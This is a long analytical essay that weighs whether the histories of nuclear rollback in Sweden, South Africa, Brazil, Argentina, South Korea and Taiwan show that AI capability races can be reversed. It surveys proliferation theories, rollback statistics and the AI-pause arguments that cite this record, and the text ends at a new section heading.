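# Nuclear Rollback as Evidence That AI Capability Races Can Be Reversed

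## What is nuclear rollback, and what is it said to show about AI?

Nuclear rollback is a government's decision to slow or end its nuclear weapons programme, or to dismantle weapons it has already built. Sweden and South Korea ended their weapons work before they had a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Some people who want to slow or halt AI development cite this history, or more often the small number of nuclear-armed states, as evidence that competitors can stop short of a dangerous technology. Others argue that if a technology is possible, somebody will build it. Many governments and analysts thought that about the bomb in the 1960s, and they were mostly wrong.

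### The forecasts that failed

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel), with many others to follow as costs fell. Four of the eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa, went on to build weapons, but the wider spread he expected never happened.

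Many others made the same mistake. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960, when only three countries had atomic weapons, that no country physically able to make them had yet resisted doing so. Moeed Yusuf surveyed the forecasts of 1949 to 1964 and found that the great majority treated further spread as inevitable. After India exploded a device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired weapons since. Robichaud thinks the forecasters went wrong partly because they took the barriers to be technical when they were political, and so assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one.

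The hardest part of a nuclear weapons programme is usually producing the fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium whose atoms can split in a chain reaction fast enough to explode. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Engineers must then turn the material into a working device and fit it to a missile or an aircraft. Civilian nuclear power can also use enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a state with an advanced nuclear industry may have much of what it needs to build a bomb, whether or not it wants one. Specialists call that ability nuclear latency.

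The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects these states to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under a basic agreement, its inspectors see the sites and material that a state declares, which allowed Iraq to hide a weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War. A stricter protocol, in force in about 140 states, gives inspectors more access.

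The treaty was weak at first. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out, and Robichaud compares the treaty in those years to a white picket fence. It now has 191 members, but its rules still allow them to enrich uranium, separate plutonium and come very close to having a weapon.

### Stopping while keeping the option

Because states can lawfully come so close, it is hard to say when one has given up. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002/03) did most to set the terms for discussing this. Levite, a scholar who has also held senior posts in Israel's defence ministry and atomic energy commission, calls rollback "nuclear reversal". *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again* (2004), a notice for a later talk from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes the subject as government decisions to slow or stop weapons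 programmes that had official approval. Slowing an approved programme is enough under this definition, but the state itself must decide to do it, so an air raid that wrecks a reactor does not count.

Levite's second concept is nuclear hedging. In the definition, which Bowen and Moran (2015) quote in *Living with nuclear hedging*, a hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons", based on its own technical ability to produce them within several weeks to a few years. The appearance matters because a state can gain influence if others merely think it could build a bomb. Bowen and Moran shorten the definition to "nuclear latency with intent". They include intent because a state can build an advanced nuclear industry for reasons unrelated to weapons, and from outside this can look like hedging.

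Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, order these conditions by roughly how far a state is from having a weapon. A merely latent state is more than two years away. A hedging state has deliberately created the option to build one but is still more than six months away. A "threshold" state could have at least one explosive device within about three to six months of deciding to build it. The next stage is having components ready to assemble, and the last is having finished weapons.

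A government that rolls back moves down this scale, but the definition doesn't require it to reach the bottom. It can stop at hedging and stay there for decades. Levite places hedging between the pursuit of weapons and rollback, and concludes that buying time is the key component of a non-proliferation strategy. Levite also thinks some of the states that held back might resume under the right circumstances. South Korea, for example, abandoned a weapons programme in the 1970s, but Levite and Dalton report that many of its politicians now urge it to develop nuclear latency, explicitly as a capability to build weapons.

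Hedging has its own dangers. During the Middle East conflict that began in October 2023, Iran could have produced a bomb fairly soon after deciding to, and its enemies had to take that into account. But as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) points out, a state in that position has no bomb yet to protect it, and its programme can be disrupted. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

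### How often do states turn back?

The share of states that have turned back from nuclear weapons depends on which states are counted. Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, estimates that roughly three times as many states have given up nuclear weapons, or the pursuit of them, as have kept arsenals. With nine arsenals, that implies that about 27 of 36 states turned back, or 75 per cent. Levite and Dalton's count gives a similar share. They write that some thirty states explored getting nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and that most stopped short or reversed course. They name seven that went further. India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel got weapons, while Iraq and Iran have so far been halted by others. That leaves about 23 of the 30.

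Most of the states counted in these rates had no bomb to give up. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has given them all up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up all the weapons on their soil, but they had inherited them when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and the Soviet Union, which led the original race, both built the bomb and neither gave it up. Russia kept the Soviet arsenal, and it and the United States have made deep cuts since the end of the Cold War, when the two sides together held 57,000 weapons by Robichaud's figure.

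| Who is counted | Turned back | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that explored weapons, 1950s to 1980s (Levite and Dalton) | about 23 | about 30 | 77% |
| States that pursued or held weapons (Mehta) | about 27 | about 36 | 75% |
| States that built or inherited weapons | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| States that built weapons | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Leaders of the race | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The figures at the top of the table are also the least reliable. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates, and many later academic studies, were too alarmist and ascribed a desire for weapons to states that had little or none. Counting these false alarms as rollbacks inflates the number of successes. If a third of Mehta's 27 successes were false alarms, the rate would drop to 18 out of 27, or 67 per cent. If two-thirds were, it would be 9 out of 18, or 50 per cent. Nobody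 knows the right correction, but Robichaud counts only about a dozen countries that seriously considered or pursued weapons from the 1950s on, well under half of Levite and Dalton's thirty.

Lists of successes tend to blur these differences. A Carnegie Endowment list names 13 states that "eschewed or abandoned" weapons programmes. It includes South Africa, as well as Kazakhstan, which inherited its weapons. It also includes Japan, although Levite and Dalton see little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans even for a weapons option. Dismantling a bomb and declining to start a programme are both kinds of restraint, but they are not equally hard, and the second is little evidence of whether anyone can reverse a race already under way.

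### What writers on AI take from the record

Robichaud makes the fullest case of the writers considered here. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. Robichaud replies that "the possible is not inevitable", and the essay draws three lessons for AI. First, weak early rules can grow stronger, as the nuclear rules did over three decades, prompted by India's test and the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme. Second, regulators need a choke point, and computing power is probably one for AI, as fissile material is for bombs. Third, norms matter, because most leaders who could have acquired nuclear weapons chose not to pursue them.

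Robichaud names South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as rollback cases, but gives them only two sentences. The argument rests on the much larger number of states that weighed the drawbacks and never built a bomb, so it is about limiting the spread of weapons. Robichaud acknowledges that efforts to restrain the states that already had them were less successful.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The supplement's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban* responds to the worry that some country would cheat. It argues that a leader who expected a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of death might gamble, but one who understood that the technology would kill everyone would have no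 reason to. Allied powers could deter leaders who were not convinced, by force if necessary. The supplement cites as precedent eighty years of fairly successful management of nuclear proliferation and the American strike on Iran in June 2025.

It names no state that gave up a programme, and the strike on Iran is a poor substitute for such an example. Bombing can delay a programme, but the state has not chosen to stop, and it may become more determined to build a weapon. Levite and Dalton warn that after the later American and Israeli war with Iran, some states, including Iran, may conclude that being close to a bomb is not enough and that they need one.

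In a broader argument for a pause, nuclear weapons are one of several technologies that regulation or taboo has held back, along with geoengineering, the genetic modification of people and, for decades, new nuclear power stations in the United States. Here too, the nuclear evidence is that few states have the bomb, not that any state gave it up. The argument also includes a distinction that matters for AI, between preventing an invention and preventing its spread. Once a technology exists, others know that it works and can copy the design, so it should be easier to stop the first builder than the tenth. Nuclear history offers little support for the idea that the first builder is easier to stop, since nobody stopped the first country to build the bomb.

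Academic work on AI has mostly looked elsewhere in nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that only proposed stretching existing treaties to cover particular uses of AI. That left 43 works, which the review sorts into four problem areas:

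- the early development and governance of a transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Rollback is not among them, and the review's discussion of the 43 works mentions no state that abandoned a weapons programme. Individual works may still discuss one, but the search terms Hatz lists include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" and none specific to reversal. The recurring cases are the IAEA, the NPT, the Manhattan Project and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946.

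Of the cases in the review, the Baruch Plan comes closest to a leading state reversing course. The plan, proposed when only the United States had the bomb, would have transferred states' dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, describe those years as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and both countries continued their nuclear weapons programmes.

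Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that it can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. That is fair, but the analogy must be closer when rollback is cited as evidence, and how much closer depends on the claim.

South Africa dismantled nuclear weapons it had built itself, and one such case is enough to show that stopping is possible. But South Africa was a late entrant with only six bombs, and its decision did not change the race between the superpowers.

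Using the record as a success rate is much riskier, because it requires deciding which row of the table AI developers belong in. If they would be giving up superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, they resemble states with a programme and no bomb. If they would be giving up the powerful systems they already run and sell, they are closer to the states with arsenals. In either case, the last row may be the relevant one for the leading firms and countries.

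The record may be most useful for understanding what makes states stop, which does not depend on the overall rate of rollback. Mehta stresses sanctions and face-saving rewards, backed by the threat of force. Levite stresses the political climate that the United States created. Robichaud suspects that a shared norm may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at what particular governments thought they would lose by stopping, and at states that faced similar pressure but carried on.

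## Why did Sweden, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina stop?

The four countries had reached different points when they stopped. Sweden had got as far as design work, while South Africa had a finished arsenal. Brazil and Argentina had plants that could have led to bomb material, but no one has shown that either government had ordered a weapon. Their reasons for stopping also differed, and scholars still argue over most of them.

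### What the theories predict

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sorts explanations of why states build or give up nuclear weapons into three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat, above all a nuclear-armed rival, and has no reliable ally. It gives the bomb up when the threat fades. In the domestic politics model, nuclear weapons serve particular domestic groups, such as laboratory scientists, parts of the armed forces or politicians looking for votes, and the programme ends when those groups lose power. In the norms model, leaders build or renounce weapons because of what they think a modern and legitimate state should do. Sagan thinks each model explains some cases well and others badly.

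The evidence is also easy to misread. Leaders like to say they acted for national security, and Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a decision and work backwards to find a threat they assume caused it.

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) offers a more specific domestic theory. Leaders who stay in power by opening their economies to trade and foreign investment tend to avoid the bomb, because they would lose markets, capital and reputation by pursuing it. Leaders who rely on self-sufficiency, state industry and nationalism have less to lose, and can use a weapons programme to win support. Solingen developed the theory mainly on East Asia and the Middle East after 1968. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers, she argues that the security model can't explain why so many insecure states without a protector, including Vietnam, Egypt and Jordan, have no nuclear weapons.

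In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans looks instead at individual leaders. He argues that those who seek the bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as locked in conflict with an outside enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. Fear makes them want the bomb, and pride convinces them that they can manage it. Few leaders combine the two, which would explain why few states have the bomb. Solingen considers this kind of explanation incomplete, because domestic politics filters every motive for a nuclear decision, and a leader with these beliefs still has to win and keep power.

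Mitchell Reiss relies the least on any single explanation. His *Without the Bomb* (1988) includes a study of Sweden, and *Bridled Ambition* (1995) covers South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Both books attribute restraint to a mix of domestic pressures, relations with allies and rivals, and international rules.

### Sweden postponed the decision

Sweden was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and its defence researchers began studying atomic weapons in 1945. The state planned a nuclear industry around plutonium-producing reactors that could run on Swedish natural uranium. In 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons. Planners later considered building about a hundred small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Sweden never separated enough plutonium for a bomb.

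The Social Democrats, who led the government, were divided. Tage Erlander, the prime minister, at first leaned towards the weapon, while the foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it. The party's women's federation came out against it in 1956, and a wider protest campaign followed. The Conservatives and most senior officers wanted the bomb. Erlander put off the decision and kept the option open, a policy known as nuclear hedging, largely because a firm choice either way might have broken up his party. From 1958 the government allowed only "protection research", which officially concerned defence against nuclear attack but covered much of what a bomb designer would need to know. In 1959 a party committee recommended that Sweden keep its "freedom of action".

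Support for a Swedish bomb fell while the government waited. Officers saw that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Public opinion, which had leaned slightly towards the bomb in the late 1950s, turned firmly against it, and Swedish diplomats became prominent in the disarmament talks at Geneva. In 1968 the government formally gave up the option and signed the NPT.

Sweden, a democracy, debated the bomb in public and decided against it, which fits the domestic politics and norms models. But its voters didn't know how much outside help the country could expect. A government commission confirmed in 1994 that Sweden had secretly prepared, from about 1950, to receive Western military help in a war. By 1960 American policy was to discourage a Swedish bomb and to be ready to help Sweden resist a Soviet attack. Under the security model, a state that expects such help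 has less need for its own deterrent.

Even so, unofficial protection can't explain the timing, because the secret preparations were already under way when Swedlund was pressing hardest for the bomb. No treaty obliged anyone to defend Sweden, either. The preparations probably made it safer to go without the bomb, while party politics and defence budgets decided when Sweden gave up the option. The openness to trade that Solingen's theory emphasises can't by itself explain the change either, because Sweden lived by exports both when it was working towards a bomb and when it stopped.

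### South Africa dismantled six bombs

South Africa's programme began in 1971, when the minister of mines authorised research at the Atomic Energy Board. By the scientists' account, the aim was "peaceful nuclear explosions" for mining and civil engineering work such as excavation. A team tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved a few devices and a secret test site in the Kalahari. Cuban troops intervened in Angola in October 1975, after these decisions, though de Klerk later cited the intervention as a reason for the programme. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, P. W. Botha shifted the work towards weapons in 1978, a month after taking office as prime minister.

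Sagan notes that the designers had not consulted the military, and that their first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. Armscor, the state arms organisation, took over and redesigned it. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* records that by 1989 South Africa had six bombs and was building a seventh. The government planned to use them mainly as a threat. If Soviet-backed forces endangered the country, the government would reveal the arsenal and, if necessary, explode a bomb over the ocean, hoping to shock the United States into intervening.

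Accounts date the end of South Africa's programme anywhere from 1989 to 1991, mostly because they refer to different steps. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and immediately asked for a report on dismantling the bombs. He later dated the decision to that year (Gulf News, *South Africa*). The uranium enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990. De Klerk signed the formal order, "Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons", which is dated 26 February 1990 (Republic of South Africa, 1990). In his 1993 speech, he also said that earlier decisions took final effect in early 1990 (Foreign Affairs, 1993).

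In 1989 de Klerk decided to dismantle the weapons, and he gave the written order in February 1990, but the physical work came later. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, cites the analyst David Albright as saying that dismantling began in July 1990 and that all the weapons' uranium had been removed and melted down by 6 September 1991. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, reports de Klerk as saying that the deterrent no longer existed when South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Both dates can be right if workers had taken the bombs apart by that July and finished processing the uranium in September.

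De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only on 24 March 1993. By then staff had burned the designs and the records of how the government had reached its decisions. SIPRI (2020), a technical history from the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that most analysts had already assumed a programme existed, and that South Africa had declared hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium after joining the treaty. Stumpf said the country's internal political transformation had not been "conducive" to an earlier announcement.

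In the speech, de Klerk gave reasons that fit the security model: a ceasefire in Angola, the 1988 agreement on independence for neighbouring Namibia, and the end of the Cold War. Sagan doubts that these were the only reasons. Before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk had already asked for the report on dismantling. The government's burning of the records also suggests that it feared what the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, might do with a nuclear programme. It may also have feared that white extremists would seize the weapons.

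The point about the Berlin Wall is weaker than it looks, because the Angolan ceasefire and the Namibian agreement both came before de Klerk took office. The dates in early 1990 are better evidence for Sagan. On 2 February, the day after the enrichment plant closed, de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. Nelson Mandela left prison on 11 February, and de Klerk signed the dismantling order on 26 February. Apartheid had not ended, and the first election open to all adults was four years away, but de Klerk could see that power might change hands. The government already had no use for the bombs because the threat had faded, and the coming transition made them a liability.

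A wish to rejoin the world economy may also have mattered. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that de Klerk halted the programme in anticipation of joining the NPT, which would fit Solingen's theory. Hymans's theory points to the change of leader from Botha to de Klerk. But the leader, the military threat and the prospects of white rule all changed within about two years, so a single case can't separate their effects. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that domestic politics and norms depend on security. South Africa offers some support for this, since de Klerk would have found it much harder to open talks with the ANC while the war in Angola continued.

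### Brazil and Argentina stopped together

Brazil signed a deal with West Germany in 1975 for eight power reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. When the deal faltered under American pressure, Brazil's armed forces began secret programmes. The navy built centrifuges to enrich uranium, the army planned a reactor that could produce plutonium, and the air force experimented with enrichment by laser. Only the navy succeeded. Argentina, also under military rule, built an enrichment plant, separated plutonium in a laboratory and began work on a larger reprocessing plant.

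Relations improved over almost two decades, beginning with a quarrel about water rather than bombs.

| Date | Step | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle a dispute over dams on the Paraná river | Military rulers in Argentina and Brazil |
| May 1980 | The two nuclear commissions agree on joint research and exchanges of material | Military rulers |
| November 1985 | Declaration of Iguaçu commits both to peaceful use and sets up a joint nuclear committee | Alfonsín in Argentina, Sarney in Brazil, both civilians |
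| 1987 and 1988 | The presidents visit each other's enrichment plants | Alfonsín and Sarney |
| November 1990 | Joint declaration promises a formal system of mutual inspection | Menem in Argentina, Collor in Brazil |
| July 1991 | Guadalajara treaty bans all nuclear explosives and provides for ABACC | Menem and Collor |
| December 1991 | Both countries and ABACC sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA | Menem and Collor |
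| 1995 and 1998 | Argentina, then Brazil, joins the NPT | Civilian governments |

Sagan explains the reversals in Argentina and Brazil by domestic politics. After the military regimes fell, banks, exporting firms and state monetary agencies gained influence. They wanted access to world markets and had no use for expensive nuclear projects that served the military and the atomic bureaucracy. Sagan takes this argument from Solingen's earlier work on the two countries. The argument fits Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor particularly well, since both launched radical economic reforms in 1990 and made binding nuclear commitments within two years.

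Democracy alone explains less of the reversal. Military rulers signed the 1980 agreement, and the first civilian presidents did not set up a formal inspection system. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle, 1999), a summary of a workshop for officials and scholars, reports that José Sarney did not support the inspections that Raúl Alfonsín and Brazil's previous president-elect had discussed. Sarney also faced resistance from the Brazilian military.

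The security model explains more than Sagan allows. Sagan argues that threats had not diminished, and that losing the Falklands War to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 should have made Argentina want a bomb more. *"A verification cotton" between crystals (2025)*, a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, describes how the war also drew Argentina closer to Brazil. Brazil unofficially helped Argentina with logistics and handled its consular affairs in Britain, and both militaries then began to worry more about threats from outside the continent than about each other. Together with the settlement over the dams, this removed much of the reason for a regional nuclear rivalry, even if the war also made Argentina more hostile to Britain.

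Brazil and Argentina adopted international nonproliferation norms late. Both considered the NPT discriminatory and joined only after they had begun inspecting each other's facilities. Wheeler, in *How Brazil and Argentina defused their nuclear rivalry*, gives more credit to personal trust between the leaders. Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney did visit each other's secret nuclear plants, which supports that view, but both had left office before the two countries signed their inspection treaty.

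### Was it ever a weapons race?

Brazil and Argentina were probably not racing to build nuclear weapons, although each sometimes feared that they were. Doyle finds little evidence that either government ever made a concrete decision to build them. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) reaches the same conclusion after two decades in which confidential papers came to light. It describes secret work on technologies that could have prepared both countries to build a bomb later.

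José Goldemberg oversaw Brazil's nuclear programme as a minister, so he is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one. Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. A secret paper of Brazil's National Security Council from November 1984 listed producing nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful purposes, as an objective. At an air force base in the Amazon, Brazil dug a shaft that might have served for a nuclear test, and Collor went there in 1990 to close it symbolically. Doyle also notes that Goldemberg once told an interviewer that the air force would have designed a nuclear explosive.

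Brazilian officials compared themselves with Argentina. A secret 1981 study warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. But the next year, Brazilian intelligence agents in Buenos Aires concluded that Argentina wasn't building one. The two countries had not fought each other since 1828, and they backed each other's refusal to join the NPT. Hymans argues that Argentina's leaders were proud of their nuclear industry but did not fear Brazil enough to want a bomb.

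Brazil and Argentina were competing over nuclear latency, and each had some suspicion about what the other might do next. Their agreement is good evidence that rivals can stop at that stage, but much weaker evidence that they can stop once they are building weapons as fast as they can.

### How the mutual inspections work

ABACC, the agency set up under the 1991 treaty, has Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. The countries keep accounts of their nuclear material under a common system. ABACC analyses the figures, then sends inspectors to check them against what is in the plants. The inspectors weigh material, take measurements and collect samples, and cameras and other equipment monitor some sites between visits. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that in 2020 the agency carried out 114 inspections and made 70 further visits to check the design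 of facilities. It covers 77 sites on about $5 million a year, funded equally by the two governments.

Most ABACC inspectors know the machinery well because they work in their own country's nuclear industry and serve the agency only during missions. The agency has no laboratory of its own, so a Brazilian sample may go to Argentina for analysis.

Negotiators first planned for the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear commissions to inspect each other's plants directly. But a discrepancy in the accounts would have set one government against the other, so they chose an independent agency that could investigate it first. One Brazilian safeguards expert compared the new agency to cotton wool between two crystals. Brazil also worried that international inspectors might steal industrial secrets.

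Mutual inspection by Brazil and Argentina did not satisfy all outsiders. Some foreign observers had feared in the 1980s that the two countries might build a bomb together, and their own inspectors could not convincingly rule that out. Major nuclear suppliers kept their export controls until the IAEA also had a role. Under the four-party agreement, which took effect in 1994, ABACC and the IAEA both apply safeguards.

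The agency followed a long rapprochement. Two of its directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them, Sonia Fernández Moreno, doubted that a similar agency would work elsewhere, because trust in South America had begun among engineers and only later spread to politicians.

### Finished weapons are harder to give up

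Wilfred Wan and Solingen warn that giving up finished weapons is politically much harder than stopping earlier. Of these four countries, only South Africa gave up finished weapons, and it did so under unusually favorable conditions. The arsenal was small and secret, so de Klerk didn't have to persuade voters to part with it. His outgoing government also had a reason to keep the bombs from its successor.

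A nuclear programme the public knows about can gain supporters quickly. When India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, Sagan reports, 91 per cent of literate adults knew about it within weeks, and nine in ten of those said they were personally proud. Support for the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, rose by a third in a month, though she was also breaking a rail strike at the time. Any Indian leader who wanted to end the programme after that would have had to give up something the public already valued.

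## Did outside pressure and promises make other states stop, and did the results last?

South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine and Libya all gave up nuclear weapons or programmes while the United States was pressing them to. Levite gives American policy most of the credit for nuclear restraint in general. He argues that the spread of nuclear weapons predicted in the 1960s did not happen because the United States created a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back or stop.

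Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives the United States less credit. Of the roughly thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons, more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of its fourteen NATO allies had considered them, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. American protection did not stop governments from wanting a bomb. Lanoszka concludes that the United States finds it easier to prevent a government's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it once the government has begun to act on it.

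Japan shows how restraint could come about without much pressure. It bought about 90 per cent of its imported uranium and enrichment services from the United States, which gave Presidents Nixon and Ford strong leverage over its nuclear industry, but they hardly used it. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, after its prime minister had slowly built a majority at home. Even supporters of the treaty first wanted assurance that the United States would still defend Japan. This fits Levite's idea of a favourable climate better than it fits coercion.

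### What the statistical studies can tell us

Mehta argues that governments give up nuclear programmes when outsiders offer rewards that let leaders stop without losing face, and punish them if they continue. The offers work best when backed by a threat of force, because a leader could otherwise take the reward and keep working on the bomb. A threat alone gives a leader no benefit to show for backing down.

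Mehta tests the theory statistically across many programmes, treating the United States as the main outside power, and then studies India, Iran and North Korea in detail. In the statistics, Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent. The reviewer Vivek Thangam objects that this puts sanctions on a few individuals in the same category as cutting a whole industry off from the world economy. Thangam also asks whether American threats gave some governments their original reason for wanting a bomb.

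*(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones, 2016) uses a multistate model, which sorts countries by nuclear status, such as having no programme, pursuing weapons or having them. The model estimates how various factors change a country's chance of moving from one status to another, including backwards. Two of these factors raise the chance of moving both forwards and backwards.

Mattiacci and Jones argue that states with nuclear latency, meaning they already have the technology to build weapons, are more likely to pursue and acquire them, but also more likely to reverse, because they could restart easily. *Atomic Ambiguity* counts 31 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. If Mattiacci and Jones are right, some governments rolled back their programs because doing so committed them to little.

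They also found that the non-proliferation regime (the NPT and the rules around it) discourages states without a programme from starting one, but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. One possible reason is that a government willing to start a programme despite the treaty is unusually determined. The regime may have deterred the states that would have given up most easily, without making the others more stubborn.

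The same kind of selection makes it hard to measure whether pressure works. Suppose twenty governments want a bomb, and ten depend so heavily on American trade that fear of sanctions keeps them from starting. The other ten start, the United States imposes sanctions, and none stops. A study of those ten programmes would find that sanctions always fail, even though the threat of sanctions had deterred half the governments.

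Pressure can also look more effective than it is if Washington presses hardest where it expects to succeed. Lanoszka thinks South Korea was one of these easy targets. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how effective pressure is, and Scheinman (2021) raises the same problem about judgments on proliferation generally in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*.

### South Korea and Taiwan tried again

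South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States, and American troops and nuclear weapons on its soil, when it began working towards its own bomb. In 1970 Nixon announced that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions there, cutting the force from 61,000 to 40,000. The military ruler, Park Chung-hee, had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight in Vietnam, and his government had thought this would keep the Americans in Korea. The government set up two weapons agencies that August and started a nuclear weapons programme, Project 890, in 1972. By 1974 it had hired a French company to design a reprocessing plant and was arranging to buy a Canadian reactor well suited to making plutonium.

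Lanoszka attributes South Korea's nuclear weapons programme more to the American troop withdrawal than to the threat from North Korea, which had attacked Park's residence in 1968 without prompting him to start one. The number of American nuclear weapons in the South had not changed, so Park seems to have cared more about the troops. Lanoszka admits that no direct evidence links the withdrawal to the programme, but the timing fits, and Park spent much of 1970 asking the United States to delay the decision.

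American officials detected South Korea's programme in late 1974, a few months after India's test. The Ford administration threatened to stop financing the country's second nuclear power reactor. The threat was serious because South Korea imported more than half its energy, up from less than a tenth before its industrial boom, and the United States dominated the market for reactors and their fuel. The United States also pressed France and Canada not to supply sensitive technology. In return, it kept its remaining troops in South Korea and offered advanced conventional weapons. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and France later agreed to withdraw its help with reprocessing.

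Some people involved said in interviews decades later that Washington had also threatened to end the alliance, but Lanoszka found no document containing an unambiguous threat to do so. A British ambassador's note from the time records a narrower threat to cut off economic aid and remove the American nuclear weapons. Threatening to end the alliance would have undermined efforts to reassure the government, which wanted the bomb because it feared abandonment.

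The settlement soon came under strain. Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November 1976 after promising to pull American ground troops out of South Korea. That same month, by one account, Park told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry on a full scale "without making much noise". Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but in the 1980s South Korean scientists broke inspection rules with experiments in separating plutonium and enriching uranium. Those experiments show that signing the NPT had not settled the matter, though they don't prove that the government planned to build weapons.

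Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor of the type India later used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In 1976 and 1977 the United States, which supplied Taiwan with reactor fuel and protection, made it stop its reprocessing work. In 1979 Washington recognised the government in Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Secret work continued until January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

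Scheinman says American pressure played an "outsized role" in ending both programmes, and it is hard to disagree. But Washington had to apply it more than once, and in Taiwan it relied on a spy to know when pressure was needed. Washington also gave both governments a reason to try again by beginning to withdraw as their protector.

South Koreans are again debating whether to build nuclear weapons. North Korea now has nuclear weapons and missiles that may be able to reach American cities, so some South Koreans doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear attack to defend Seoul. Polls in 2025 found large majorities in favour of a South Korean bomb. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office that June, has rejected one. But in a joint fact sheet with South Korea in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there, and approved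 South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. The United States had tried for decades to keep enrichment and reprocessing out of the country. These technologies would give South Korea the latency that many of its politicians want, meaning the ability to build a bomb quickly if it chose to.

### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

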